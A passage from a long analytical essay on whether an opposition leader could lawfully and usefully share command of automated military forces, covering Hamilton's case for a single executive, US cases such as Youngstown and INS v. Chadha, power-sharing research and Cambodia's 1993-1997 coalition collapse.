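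A reserved share survives a landslide as long as the winner cannot repeal it. A party with two-thirds of the Bundestag could abolish the share by amending the constitution if it also had two-thirds of the Bundesrat. A law could combine the two methods by requiring both a supermajority and some votes from outside the governing parties. The opposition would then keep a veto even after a crushing defeat, but the law would again have to define who counts as the opposition.

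## The case for undivided command, and what the US Constitution allows

Asking anyone to consent to a military order takes time and lets the person who gave the order blame someone else for the result. Alexander Hamilton raised both objections in *The Federalist 70* in March 1788, when New York had yet to decide whether to ratify the US Constitution. The essay remains the classic argument for giving one person executive power.

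### Hamilton's argument for a single commander

Hamilton wanted an executive with "energy", the ability to act firmly and quickly, and named unity as its first ingredient. He argued that one person decides faster than a group and keeps secrets better, and that a group gets worse at both as it grows. A country loses this unity if it has two equal rulers, as Rome did with its consuls, or if its one ruler needs a council's agreement to act. A command share would put a president in much the same position as the ruler who needs a council's agreement.

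Hamilton admitted that his objections applied less strongly to a council than to a pair of equal rulers. But he thought a scheming faction in the council could paralyse the government, and honest disagreement alone would make it slow and weak.

He also thought that people asked to approve a plan often oppose it because they had no part in making it or dislike those who did, and that once they have said no, pride commits them to defeating it. This concern applies closely to opposition leaders. The members of Stone's committee, for example, could have refused a nuclear strike but would have had no part in planning it.

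Hamilton accepted such quarrels in a legislature, where delay often improves a law and restrains the majority, and where the argument ends once the members have voted. He thought quarrels in an executive would continue for as long as the government was carrying out a plan, and he considered this most dangerous in war. In *The Federalist 74*, he added that even the states that gave their governors a council had mostly left military authority to the governor alone.

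Hamilton's argument about blame drew on New York, where the governor shared the power of appointment with a council. After some scandalous appointments, the governor blamed the council and the council blamed his nominations, so voters could not tell whom to punish. Hamilton thought a shared executive would weaken the force of public opinion and make misconduct harder to discover.

Hamilton also denied that a council would protect liberty. He argued that the proposed councils, with six to twelve members, were small enough for one clever leader to unite, and that together the members would have more influence than any single ruler. He cited the decemvirs, ten Roman officials who usurped power together. He thought a lone ruler would attract closer suspicion. Hamilton did not have in mind a council with a seat reserved for the ruler's chief rival, who would be harder to recruit into such a plot.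 But his warning does apply to a committee whose members could strike private bargains.

The argument about blame works better for an ordinary military failure than for a seizure of power. If an air strike kills the wrong people, voters can punish the president who ordered it, but a president who uses the armed forces to cancel the next election does not have to face them. Hamilton also counted on legal punishment, which the Supreme Court restricted in *Trump v. United States* (2024). The ruling gave former presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for exercising their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the decision would protect a president who organised a military coup to hold on to power.

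Hamilton considered the possibility of a disloyal president. Some critics wanted the legislature to approve pardons for treason, because the president might be involved in the plot. Hamilton conceded that there were strong reasons for this. His main reply was that a well-timed pardon can end a rebellion, and that the opportunity might pass while the legislature was assembling. "The loss of a week, a day, an hour, may sometimes be fatal," he wrote. His argument therefore depended on the need for speed, which matters much more for some orders than for others.

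### Speed and deterrence

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and its allies had larger conventional forces in Europe than NATO. NATO tried to deter an attack by threatening to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing. Chapman Cox, the Defense Department's general counsel, wrote to Stone that this worked only if an aggressor believed NATO was ready to use every weapon it had. He argued that an extra step before first use would threaten NATO's ability to deter an attack.

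Alton Frye answered that the president had already agreed to several extra steps. In the Federation of American Scientists' published transcript of its 1985 conference, he described what General Bernard Rogers, NATO's commander in Europe, would do before using nuclear weapons. Rogers would first warn governments that a request might be coming. He would then seek approval from NATO's political authorities, consult the defence ministers of every member country and send his request to Washington and London at the same time. American cruise missiles in Britain could not leave their bases without a Royal Air Force unit. Frye saw no reason why a role for Congress would ruin deterrence if it could survive all these steps.

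Stone found it unacceptable that 15 allied governments would debate first use while Congress did not. He thought Congress could deliberate at the same time as the allies, so involving it need not add delay.

This is good evidence that there would be time to ask Congress, but weaker evidence about the effect of a veto. In its guidelines, NATO promised consultation and gave "special weight" to the countries most directly affected, but did not require every ally's consent. A committee with a veto would give an enemy a new reason to hope, because the committee might refuse. One participant suggested that deterrence would be unaffected because the Soviet Union would never believe a president would obey the committee, but this defense of the proposal assumes that it would fail. Frye thought nobody could predict Soviet expectations well enough to let them outweigh constitutional principle.

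John Norton Moore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, raised a different danger. If the committee refused, the president might decide that the law was unconstitutional and fire one nuclear weapon anyway. The enemy would then have to choose its response while members of the committee were trying to impeach the president. Moore thought that a disputed law could cause a constitutional crisis when one would be most dangerous.

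Automated forces that checked for consent would make it harder for the president to defy the consent requirement openly. But the president could show technicians a legal opinion that the check had never been valid and tell them to remove it. A command share therefore needs a firm legal basis as well as secure keys.

More recent critics of congressional involvement depart somewhat from Hamilton's case for undivided command. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Unchecked and Unbalanced?* concludes that constitutional and strategic problems weigh against a stronger role for Congress in nuclear launches. But it proposes requiring the secretary of defense and the attorney general to agree to first use. Their agreement would give the president political and legal cover, and military officers would not have to judge for themselves whether the order was lawful.

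Jonas and McWhorter (2021), in *Nuclear Launch Authority*, would require the president to get the agreement of the vice president and the defense secretary before a nuclear first strike, but not before retaliating. They reject consultation as too weak a check. They also reject a vote of Congress, because a leak might prompt the enemy to strike first, and a veto for the Speaker, because it could lead to political bargaining. They ask whether anyone could imagine Donald Trump seeking Nancy Pelosi's approval for a first strike.

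These writers defend a united executive, which is different from command by one person. Their plans might stop an impulsive president, but every keyholder would still belong to the administration. A rival's approval is most useful when an order targets the president's rivals, though it is hard to imagine the president asking for it.

The deterrence argument hardly applies to such an order, because deterring foreign enemies does not require them to believe that the president can send armed machines into Washington within the hour. But speed still matters in a riot or a terrorist attack.

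### Jackson's three categories

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, fund the forces, make rules for their "Government and Regulation," and pass the laws needed to carry out its powers. The Constitution does not specify who prevails if Congress forbids the president, as commander in chief, to use a weapon that Congress has paid for.

Courts usually analyze such conflicts using *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills and keep them running despite a threatened strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him. In a separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power depends partly on what Congress has done, and he distinguished three situations.

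Suppose a president orders armed drones to patrol the capital. If Congress has authorized the patrol, the president's power is at its greatest. If Congress has said nothing, the order falls into what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the president and Congress may share authority or it is unclear which of them has it. If Congress has forbidden the patrol, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and the order is lawful only if the Constitution gives the president a power over the matter that Congress cannot restrict.

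A president who ignored a statute giving others a share of command would be in this last position, and would have to claim exclusive control over the use of the armed forces. In his 2017 memorandum for Congress, Mulligan found no case in which a court had struck down a statute for intruding on the president's power to conduct military operations. The Supreme Court let a president defy a statute on foreign relations in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), but that case concerned the recognition of foreign states.

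Presidents can cite Chief Justice Salmon Chase, who wrote in 1866 that Congress may not interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". The Supreme Court quoted a similar passage with approval in 2006. But the court ruled against the president in both cases, so neither result depended on those words. Jackson himself, as attorney general in 1941, had written that the commander in chief could deploy troops and equipment as he thought best for the country's safety.

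*Little v. Barreme* (1804) supports the other side. Congress had authorized the navy to stop American ships sailing to French ports, and a captain acting on the president's broader instructions seized one sailing from a French port. The court held the seizure unlawful. Mulligan points out that the early cases from this conflict with France concerned which targets the navy could attack, and did not decide whether Congress could restrict the navy's weapons.

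The lawyers at the Federation of American Scientists' conference disagreed about such restrictions. Allan Ides of Loyola Law School thought it obvious that Congress could pay for the MX, a nuclear missile, on condition that the military only stored it, because Congress was free to buy no missiles at all. Moore replied that this argument would allow too much, since Congress is also free to have no army, yet nobody thought a congressional committee could decide whether soldiers should attack a particular hill.

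Stephen Carter of Yale agreed with Ides on this point. He argued that the president commands only the forces Congress creates, so Congress can create forces that are barred from doing certain things. His argument suits automated forces well, because Congress could refuse to buy any machine able to accept a prohibited order. During the 1972 debate on Fulbright's amendment, Senator Jacob Javits was sure that Congress could keep a weapon out of the arsenal but unsure whether it could control the use of one already there. Restrictions that Congress sets before buying the machines may therefore be safer than those it adds later.

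Congress also has a stronger claim to control forces at home. The Constitution lets it provide for calling out the militia to suppress insurrections, and presidents who use troops against unrest usually rely on the Insurrection Act, which Congress could amend. The Posse Comitatus Act forbids using the military to enforce the law unless the Constitution or a statute expressly allows it. Another statute makes it a crime to station "troops or armed men" at a polling place, except to repel armed enemies of the United States. A government might argue that drones are neither, so Congress would have to update the wording.

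### The *Chadha* decision

Even if Congress can restrict an order, it may not be able to give one of its members the power to approve it. The main obstacle is the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An immigration judge had allowed Jagdish Rai Chadha to remain in the country after he overstayed his student visa. A statute let either chamber of Congress overturn such decisions, and the House voted to overturn this one.

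The court struck down that part of the statute. Congress can change the rights or duties of people outside the legislature only by making law. Both chambers must pass the measure (bicameralism), and the president must have a chance to sign or veto it (presentment). Justice Byron White warned in dissent that the ruling doomed nearly 200 similar provisions. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result but hesitated to condemn all of them, citing the War Powers Resolution as an example of how varied they were.

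Two years later, the Federation of American Scientists and the Lawyers Alliance for Nuclear Arms Control brought constitutional lawyers to Warrenton, Virginia, to consider whether the federation's proposed committee on first use would be constitutional under *Chadha*.

Ides thought it could. He described the bill as a ban on first use that a committee could lift. A legislative veto takes back a power that the president already has, whereas under this bill he would start with no power to use nuclear weapons first. The committee would decide only whether the situation was serious enough for the president to have that option, and would not choose targets or weapons. Ides considered this decision a legislative judgement rather than part of commanding the forces.

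William Banks of Syracuse University agreed. In *First use of nuclear weapons* (Banks, 1986), he argued that the president would have a say in the committee's decision, because he would have to request permission and could decline to use it. Banks found the lack of a vote in both chambers harder to justify. He answered that the framers had split Congress into two chambers to guard against an overbearing legislature, but in matters of war had mostly feared the executive. He also argued that a committee would give Congress a part in the decision without sacrificing speed or secrecy.

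Charles Tiefer, a lawyer for the House of Representatives who had written the Senate's brief in *Chadha*, wanted to confine the decision to domestic matters, where Congress gives an official a power, sets standards for its use and lets courts enforce them. In war, the branches share power, courts rarely intervene and nobody can write the standards in advance. Tiefer thought the leaders whom members had elected could speak for Congress when there was no time for all 535 members to meet.

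Moore was certain that the committee was unconstitutional, but only had doubts about a general ban. He argued that the committee would join the chain of command during a battle. The Supreme Court also could have limited *Chadha*, as Powell wished, but it chose a broad rule.

Carter's objection was narrower. He accepted that Congress could ban first use or set conditions for it, but argued that the committee's 14 members were "not the Congress of the United States" and could not consent on its behalf. He also doubted that the committee could meet in an emergency too urgent for Congress.

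Robert Turner, a former State Department official, argued that Banks's reasoning led to absurd results. If Congress could avoid *Chadha* by calling the arrangement something other than a veto, it could also let the head of a veterans' organisation overrule the commander in chief. Ides himself conceded that supporters would be in "a lot of trouble" if courts applied the *Chadha* majority opinion literally. He hoped some of the justices who had joined it would treat starting a nuclear war differently from deporting one man.

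### Whether a committee can lift a ban

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, had already rejected a very similar arrangement in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Pierce* (1982). Congress had barred the housing department from spending money on a reorganization before January 1983 without the approval of the House and Senate appropriations committees. The court considered reading this as a prohibition that the committees could lift, which is how Ides would later read the federation's bill. It held that, read this way, the provision let the committees make law without a vote of either full chamber or a chance for the president to veto the result.

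The court then struck down the ban as well, because it doubted that the Senate would have accepted a ban with no exceptions. If a court removed the committee from a nuclear bill, it might also remove that bill's ban and give the president back sole authority. Congress could reduce this risk by stating in the bill that, without a valid committee, first use would require an act of Congress.

*Pierce* is weak authority in one respect, since the judges decided it a day after hearing the case. Two of their colleagues, Patricia Wald and Abner Mikva, complained that the opinion lumped together very different arrangements. GAO (1984), Congress's audit agency, also took a view closer to that of Ides, arguing that committee approval might be valid where the executive had no authority to begin with, though it warned that such provisions in spending laws were open to challenge. The Justice Department's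 lawyers disagreed, concluding in OLC's *Constitutionality of Committee Approval Provision in Department of Housing and Urban Development Appropriations Act* that the clause had no binding effect.

The Supreme Court's next two decisions made Ides's position harder to defend. *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) concerned a law that let the comptroller general, the head of GAO, determine spending cuts that the president had to carry out. Congress could remove the comptroller general from office, and the court held that Congress may not give the job of executing a law to someone it controls in this way. The ruling would apply even more clearly to a congressional leader, who is a member of Congress.

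The arrangement in the Supreme Court case *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991) was closer to a command share. Congress had handed two federal airports near Washington to a regional authority, on condition that a board of nine members of Congress could veto its major decisions. The members supposedly sat as individuals representing airport users, but the court treated the board as an agent of Congress. If the board's power was executive, agents of Congress could not exercise it, and if it was legislative, Congress had to use it by passing laws.

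Ides avoided the charge of interfering with military command by calling the committee's decision legislative. Under the airports ruling, a legislative decision needs a vote of both chambers and a chance for the president to veto it, while an executive decision cannot be made by members of Congress at all. His approach therefore probably fails outside military affairs, and it works within them only if courts accept Tiefer's view that war is different.

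Powell's hesitation and the Supreme Court's silence on war powers give that view some support. But most lawyers think *Chadha* left Trump free to ignore the Iran resolution, even though both chambers had passed it. A committee of 14 has a weaker claim to speak for Congress than both chambers together.

Stone distinguished a "convenient" shortcut, which *Chadha* had forbidden, from a "necessary" one that allowed Congress to use its war powers in time. This argument is stronger for a committee on nuclear first use than for one on domestic deployments, because Congress can regulate domestic deployments in advance.

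In *FEC v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1993), the D.C. Circuit held that it was unconstitutional for agents of Congress to sit on a body with executive power, even without a vote. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign-finance law, had six voting members and two non-voting ones, the secretary of the Senate and the clerk of the House. The Supreme Court dismissed the commission's appeal on procedural grounds, so the ruling stood. An opposition leader who sat without a vote on a military command council might face the same objection, but one who received briefings as a member of Congress would not be joining an executive body.

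### Rules that no court may enforce

A court might never rule on whether the Constitution allows a command share. Lawrence Shubow, a Massachusetts judge at the Federation of American Scientists' conference, asked who would bring the case and what use a ruling would be after a nuclear strike. Stone hoped that a president would propose or agree to the law, because then nobody would have reason to challenge it and it would be valid in practice. Turner answered that one president could not give away the powers of the next.

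If the president ignored an opposition leader's share of command, the leader might try to sue. In *Pierce*, the D.C. Circuit let Congressman Martin Sabo bring his case because he sat on the House Appropriations Committee and the statute gave its members a specific right to approve the reorganization. But Sabo lost because the court found the approval clause unconstitutional, and in 1997 the Supreme Court made it harder for members of Congress to sue.

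Some committee vetoes remain in use even though no court has approved them. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Controls of Agency Decisions* describes how agencies still ask committees for approval before shifting certain funds. Congress also still writes such requirements into law. A 2020 spending act that GAO examined provided no money for certain reorganizations unless the appropriations committees approved.

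Agencies have a practical reason to comply, because the same committees will decide their budgets next year. A president trying to seize power is unlikely to worry about that, and would call an informal or legally doubtful veto invalid. Many respectable lawyers would agree.

### Statute or amendment

The decisions suggest the following routes for the main designs, although no court has ruled on any of them for automated forces.

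| Design | Likely route | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An opposition leader in Congress must approve an order | Amendment | Members of Congress may not veto executive decisions |
| A committee of Congress may lift a ban | Amendment, unless courts treat war differently | A committee cannot make law |
| Congress must pass a law before the order | Statute | The president may claim exclusive power over operations |
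| Two-thirds of each chamber must approve | Amendment, if it is to last | A later majority could repeal a statute |
| Executive officials must agree | Statute | The president may claim a right to overrule or dismiss them |
| Opposition leaders receive notice, and a delay follows | Statute | The president may claim a right to act at once |

The ban on congressional vetoes would probably also defeat the proposal to give the Speaker of the House a key to nuclear launches. The proposal to give the vice president a key is more likely to survive, because the vice president is not a member of Congress. But Mulligan notes that even requiring the president to consult cabinet members might undermine the president's position at the top of the military.

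A law could try to give the opposition a share of command inside the executive branch. Congress could reserve a military key for an official from outside the president's party, much as it allows no more than three of the Federal Election Commission's six members to come from one party. But the president would normally nominate that official and could pick the most obliging member of the other party. Congress could not give the post to the opposition's leader in the Senate, because the Constitution forbids members of Congress to hold another federal office.

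The safest statute would combine a ban with notice. Congress could forbid the use of armed machines in American cities around an election unless it had passed a law allowing an exception, and require the government to tell opposition leaders before any exception took effect. GAO regarded it as still valid after *Chadha* to require an agency to report its plans and then wait, and cited a 21-day wait for urgent military building projects. A president could still object to a delay during an attack, so the law would need an exception for attacks.

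A real veto for opposition leaders would require a constitutional amendment, which needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers of Congress and ratification by 38 of the 50 states. In a closely divided country, neither party can meet those requirements alone. The same requirements would protect the veto once it was adopted, since a party that had just won the presidency and both chambers could not repeal it without the other party's help.

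### Parliamentary systems

Britain has no equivalent of *Chadha*. Ministers normally sit in Parliament, and no rule bars legislators from taking part in executive decisions. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the prime minister alone makes the final decision on using British nuclear weapons, and would consult the cabinet and the monarch if time allowed. The government sends forces abroad under the royal prerogative, a set of powers inherited from the Crown that Parliament can restrict by statute. An ordinary act could therefore require the consent of the Leader of the Opposition.

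But the next government could repeal that act with a simple majority, possibly within days. Britain could create an opposition veto far more easily than the United States could, but any governing party that found the veto inconvenient could easily remove it.

Germany's constitution specifies who commands the forces, so a binding veto for an opposition leader would probably require an amendment there too. The Federal Constitutional Court has also considered a version of Carter's objection. In 2012 it ruled that the Bundestag could not generally leave urgent decisions about the euro rescue fund to a panel of nine members, because this deprived other members of their right to take part. It made an exception for bond purchases that had to remain secret. A small committee on military orders might qualify for a similar exception if it handled only decisions that the full chamber could not make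 without revealing them.

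## Does shared command stop one side from seizing power?

Sharing military command, even if it is lawful, is worthwhile only if it makes it less likely that one party will seize power. No democracy appears to have given its opposition leader a binding veto over military orders, so researchers can't compare countries with and without one. Political scientists have studied two related questions: whether democracies last longer when minorities have guaranteed posts and vetoes, and whether former enemies who share an army after a civil war stay at peace.

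### Power-sharing and the survival of democracies

In *Safeguarding Democracy*, Graham, Miller and Strøm (2017) studied the world's democracies from 1975 to 2015. They counted a country as a democracy if it had an elected executive, free and fair legislative elections, and voting rights for most adult men. Democracy broke down 37 times in those years.

They measured power-sharing with 19 variables, most of them rules in constitutions or peace treaties. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding variables that tend to occur together, sorted the 19 into three types:

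- Inclusive institutions bring rival groups into central government. They include compulsory grand coalitions, mutual vetoes, executive posts and legislative seats reserved for particular groups, and rules that the armed forces must include all the major groups.
- Dispersive institutions give power to regions, which may raise taxes, run schools and police, and elect their own governments.
- Constraining institutions limit what anyone in power may do. They include judges with secure tenure who can overturn unconstitutional laws, protection of religious freedom, and a ban on serving soldiers in the legislature.

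An opposition leader's command share would be an inclusive institution, since it combines a veto with a reserved role.

For each country and year, the researchers estimated the chance that the country would still be a democracy five years later. They allowed for income, economic growth, dependence on oil and gas, population, ethnic divisions, the country's history of breakdowns and how democratic its neighbours were. The five-year gap matters because governments in trouble often adopt reforms shortly before they collapse, which can make the reforms look like the cause of the collapse.

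| Type of institution | Effect on survival without a recent civil war | Effect on survival within ten years after a civil war |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | None clearly detectable | 8.3% higher |
| Dispersive | None clearly detectable | 19.7% lower |
| Constraining | Higher | 20.9% higher |

The percentages compare a country near the bottom of the range for each type (the 10th percentile) with one near the top (the 90th). Democracies had, on average, a 95.1% chance of surviving five years. A rise of one standard deviation in constraining institutions, a fairly large but ordinary difference between countries, raised that chance to 97.5%, halving the risk of breakdown.

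Inclusive institutions have a good record after civil wars. Only two post-war democracies with above-average levels of them broke down, Lebanon in 1976 and Pakistan in 1999. In countries the study did not class as post-civil-war, including Britain, Germany and the United States, the estimated effect on democratic survival was slightly negative but not statistically significant. It became significant when the researchers also removed countries with an ongoing civil war from this group. They suggest guaranteed posts can make leaders less accountable to voters and shut out new parties.

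### Eight self-coups

Most of those breakdowns were not one-party seizures. The *Online Appendix for “Safeguarding Democracy”*, by Graham, Miller and Strøm, classifies the 37 as 21 military coups, eight breakdowns through civil war or violent protest, and eight self-coups, in which an elected leader overthrew the democratic system from within.

Countries with more inclusive institutions had fewer self-coups, but not fewer military coups or violent breakdowns. Countries with more constraining institutions had fewer military coups and violent breakdowns, but the estimated effect on self-coups was too uncertain to support a conclusion. The researchers think that rivals inside central government can watch a leader and act together against abuses of power. The finding on self-coups is the best statistical evidence for giving the opposition a share of command, because self-coups are the danger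 that the share is meant to prevent.

However, eight self-coups are very few for a basic model with 14 explanatory terms, and reclassifying one or two might change the answer. Because the model looks five years ahead, each self-coup appears in up to five yearly observations, which makes the sample look larger than it is. The researchers didn't test self-coups separately in countries without a recent war, so the result may come largely from countries that had one.

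The variables also differ considerably from a command share. A country has a "mutual veto" in these data if a minority can block legislation in a particular field, such as language or culture. A typical reserved post is the presidency of Lebanon, which must go to a Maronite Christian. The military variable covers which ethnic, religious, linguistic or regional groups the soldiers and officers come from, not who approves their orders. The coders recorded only whether a mutual veto existed in writing, because they could not reliably observe whether governments respected it. Whether a command share works depends mostly on whether the government respects it.

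The study's strong result for constraining institutions supports independent judges much more than it supports any particular way of commanding troops. Graham and colleagues recommend civilian control of the armed forces as one of these institutions, but the only military item in their index is the ban on serving soldiers sitting in the legislature, and the items about courts carry more weight.

Legislative checks on the executive did not predict survival once the model included the other institutions. The researchers took this as a sign that adding people with vetoes does not generally help. But inclusive institutions did better in countries that also had more of the other two types, so an opposition leader with a veto is probably safer if a court would uphold it.

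### Sharing an army after a civil war

Peace agreements deal with military command more directly. Bell, Gluckstein and colleagues (2018), in *Military Power-Sharing and Inclusion in Peace Processes*, searched 1,518 agreements from 1990 to 2015 and found 193 provisions for sharing military power, 59% of them in Africa outside North Africa. Some provisions merged rival forces. Burundi's 2000 agreement, for example, barred any ethnic group from making up more than half of the army, with the stated aim of preventing genocide and coups. Other provisions set up joint commands or turned a rebel force into a separate unit of the state's army.

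Mozambique came closest to sharing command. The governing party, Frelimo, and the rebel movement Renamo ended their civil war in 1992, and each side supplied half of the new army. According to Bell and colleagues, military orders were valid only if generals of equal rank from both sides signed them.

A joint commission supervised the new army, and the two parties at first took turns chairing it. Each waited for its turn to push through major decisions, so little happened until a United Nations official took over as chair. The arrangement then worked well enough that large-scale fighting did not return for two decades. Renamo began to remobilise in 2013, partly over alleged electoral fraud and partly because its veterans had not received the ranks and pensions they expected.

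Mozambique shows that officers from two hostile parties, Frelimo and Renamo, can run an army under a rule requiring both sides' signatures. It is weaker evidence that the rule restrained the government, because the elected president held overall command and Frelimo won every presidential election. Renamo also kept some ability to fight, which may have restrained Frelimo more than Renamo's power to withhold a signature.

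In other countries, the rival forces stayed separate under a common name. Bell and colleagues call these "forces within forces". Sudan's 2005 agreement created joint units, but each battalion still came from one army or the other. Fighters in such units may follow their old commanders as soon as political leaders fall out.

### Why the researchers disagree

Hoddie and Hartzell (2003), in *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements*, examined 16 agreements from 1980 to 1996 that shared or divided military power. Peace was significantly more likely to last where the parties fully carried out these provisions. Hoddie and Hartzell argued that carrying them out is a costly signal of commitment to peace. A leader who lets former enemies into the army gives up some war aims and risks a revolt by his own supporters, so someone who planned to resume fighting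 would be unlikely to do it.

Krebs and Licklider (2016), in *Misplaced Faith in Military Integration after Civil War*, came to nearly the opposite view after comparing 11 countries. They found the same pattern, in which countries that merged their armies more deeply were less likely to return to war:

| Depth of integration | What followed | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Substantial violence resumed | Philippines, Rwanda, Sudan, Zimbabwe |
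| Mixed | Roughly durable peace | Bosnia-Herzegovina, Democratic Republic of Congo, Sierra Leone, South Africa |
| Substantial | Fairly durable peace | Burundi, Lebanon, Mozambique |

But they could not credit the merged army with the peace in any of these countries. Specialists usually attribute the peace in Burundi and Mozambique to exhaustion and a military stalemate. In the Philippines, one rebel group was losing the war, which explains both why it accepted a shallow merger and why a stronger group took over the fighting. Sudan's earlier peace collapsed in 1983 after the president tried to integrate the army more deeply.

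The pattern could appear even if sharing an army did nothing. Suppose that 100 countries sign agreements. In 50 of them both sides truly want peace, and it lasts in 90% of those cases. In the other 50 at least one side doesn't, and peace lasts in 40%. Suppose also that 40 of the willing countries carry out the military provisions, but only ten of the unwilling ones do. Peace will last in 40 of the 50 countries that carried them out, or 80%, and in 25 of the 50 that did not, or 50%. The provisions appear to add 30 percentage points, although the difference comes entirely from what the two sides wanted.

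This selection effect can also work in reverse. Strøm, Gates and colleagues (2017) found in *Inclusion, Dispersion, and Constraint* that inclusive institutions are common in countries that have recently had a conflict. If countries adopt power-sharing because they are in danger, a simple comparison will make it look useless or harmful even where it helps.

Graham and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by predicting a country's inclusive institutions from those of its former colonial ruler, because the ruler's institutions could not be a response to the country's own later crises. They still found the post-war benefit. However, the method is valid only if colonial rulers affected later democracy solely through the institutions they passed on, and they also left behind armies, borders and schools.

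In Sustainable Security's *The Missing Link(s) Between Military Integration and Civil War Resumption*, Licklider describes how he looked for mechanisms by asking the specialist on each of the 11 countries whether a merged army had built trust between leaders, protected them, employed veterans, served as a symbol of unity or made other negotiations easier. Only the symbolic effect got even a few positive answers. No merged army fell apart because its recruits fought one another, but several could not withstand new conflicts that civilian politicians started.

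That last finding is the most useful here, because a one-party seizure of power also starts with politicians. Otherwise, these studies measure whether civil war resumed, not whether one party seized power, and a country can avoid civil war because one party has taken complete control. Licklider warns that building a strong army under a weak government led to military domination in places like Rwanda.

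### When sharing provokes a coup

People who stand to lose from a shared army may act before it exists. *The Perils of Peace* (White 2020) found that countries that had recently signed a civil war peace agreement were much more likely to have a coup, especially if the agreement merged the armed forces. Officers faced the breakup of their army and serving alongside former enemies. Selection may also explain part of this, since governments probably concede a merger most often when the rebels are strong.

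In *Power-sharing and the risks of coups in post-conflict settings*, De Bruin reports White's estimate that the risk of a coup doubles in the year after an agreement. She distinguishes coups by soldiers who fear losing their position from coups by former rebels who have gained one. In Burundi, plans to bring Hutus into a largely Tutsi army provoked two coup attempts in 2001. In Guinea-Bissau, a 1998 agreement gave former rebels half of the ministries. When the president delayed disarming his own guard, the former rebels used their new access to overthrow him.

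A share of command that only lets its holder refuse orders gives the opposition no troops, so it avoids the danger seen in Guinea-Bissau. The danger seen in Burundi remains, because a president or general who expected to lose sole control of automated forces in two years would have a reason to use them sooner.

### Cambodia, 1993 to 1997

In May 1993 the United Nations ran an election in Cambodia after more than two decades of war. Funcinpec, the royalist party of Prince Norodom Ranariddh, won 58 of the 120 seats. The Cambodian People's Party (CPP), whose leaders had governed since Vietnam drove out the Khmer Rouge in 1979, won 51. The CPP rejected the result. It still controlled the police, the provincial administration and by far the largest army, and some of its leaders briefly declared that several eastern provinces were seceding.

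Ranariddh's father, Norodom Sihanouk, brokered a compromise that made Ranariddh first prime minister and Hun Sen of the CPP second prime minister, with nominally equal powers. The new constitution required two-thirds of the assembly to approve a government, so neither party could govern without the other.

The parties shared the security ministries in the same way. Tea Chamrath of Funcinpec and Tea Banh of the CPP were joint ministers of defence, and another pair ran the interior ministry. The old party armies formally merged into the Royal Cambodian Armed Forces, with a CPP general, Ke Kim Yan, as chief of staff and a Funcinpec general, Nhek Bun Chhay, as his deputy.

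But the soldiers kept obeying their old commanders. Funcinpec's units followed Nhek Bun Chhay, and the CPP's much larger forces followed their own party's generals. Each prime minister also kept a heavily armed bodyguard. The CPP still held most local offices. In March 1996, Ranariddh complained to his party that he was a puppet prime minister and threatened to leave the coalition.

Both parties then looked for new allies among the Khmer Rouge, who had boycotted the election and were breaking up. By mid-1997, Ranariddh's negotiators were close to a deal with the last Khmer Rouge leaders, which might have brought Funcinpec experienced fighters. In June, bodyguards from the two sides exchanged fire in Phnom Penh. Hun Sen accused Ranariddh of importing weapons illegally and smuggling Khmer Rouge soldiers into the capital.

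Ranariddh left the country on July 4. Over the next two days, troops loyal to Hun Sen attacked Funcinpec's bases and offices in and around Phnom Penh and defeated its forces there. Ke Kim Yan and some other CPP commanders reportedly held their regular units back, but Hun Sen's bodyguard, the military police and a few loyal units were enough to win. United Nations human rights staff later documented dozens of executions, mostly of Funcinpec soldiers and officials. Gunmen killed Ho Sok, a senior Funcinpec official, at the interior ministry, which his party was supposed to share with the CPP.

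Hun Sen denied that this was a coup and said he had acted against illegal troops. Funcinpec had been arming itself, and some diplomats thought both sides were preparing to fight. In August the assembly replaced Ranariddh with Ung Huot, another Funcinpec minister, so the country still had two prime ministers from different parties.

Cambodia had nearly every formal protection for shared command, including joint leadership, paired ministers and a two-thirds rule, but these did not stop Hun Sen from seizing power in July 1997. Ranariddh could veto official decisions, but Hun Sen did not need a signature from him or Tea Chamrath to move the troops that obeyed the CPP.

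Cambodia is a single, extreme case. It was poor and had just come out of a long war, and the party that lost the election had most of the guns. The case shows that shared command can fail completely while every office still has the required number of holders, but it cannot show how often shared command fails.

### Whether locked weapons would have changed the result

Suppose Cambodia's army had consisted of machines that moved only with cryptographic proof of consent from both prime ministers. Hun Sen could not have used them against Funcinpec while Ranariddh refused. Ranariddh's absence would not have helped Hun Sen either, unless the system let one prime minister act alone. To this extent, cryptography would have done what paired ministers could not, because the machines, unlike soldiers, would have had no older loyalty to a party.

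But Hun Sen could still have attacked with his bodyguard and the military police. Worse, the lock would have stopped the machines from defending Funcinpec, because that order would have needed his consent. If both sides must agree before the main force can move, power stays with whichever side has the larger force not covered by the rule.

A law could reduce this danger by authorising some defensive tasks in advance. For example, machines could guard the parliament, the courts and the opposition's offices, and turn back any armed group that approached, without a new order. Their software would have to tell an attacker from a lawful police patrol, and the government's engineers might find a way to exploit its mistakes. A simpler precaution would be to limit the size and weapons of presidential guards, military police and other units that don't need the opposition's consent. Opposition inspectors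 would have to check compliance with those limits as carefully as they check the locks.

Ung Huot's appointment shows that people outside the opposition party could also choose its keyholder. If the law had let the assembly choose the first prime minister, the assembly could also have chosen who received Ranariddh's key. The machines would then have accepted Ung Huot's consent. A safer rule would let only the opposition party's own members replace its keyholder, and would block any replacement for some weeks after the government used force against that party.

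### What carries over to a settled democracy

The lesson about obedience applies almost unchanged to automated forces. Officers' party loyalties decided what Cambodia's shared army would do, and whoever controlled the software, keys and factories would decide what an automated force did. If only the government controlled them, an opposition leader's share of command would be about as weak as Tea Chamrath's post was.

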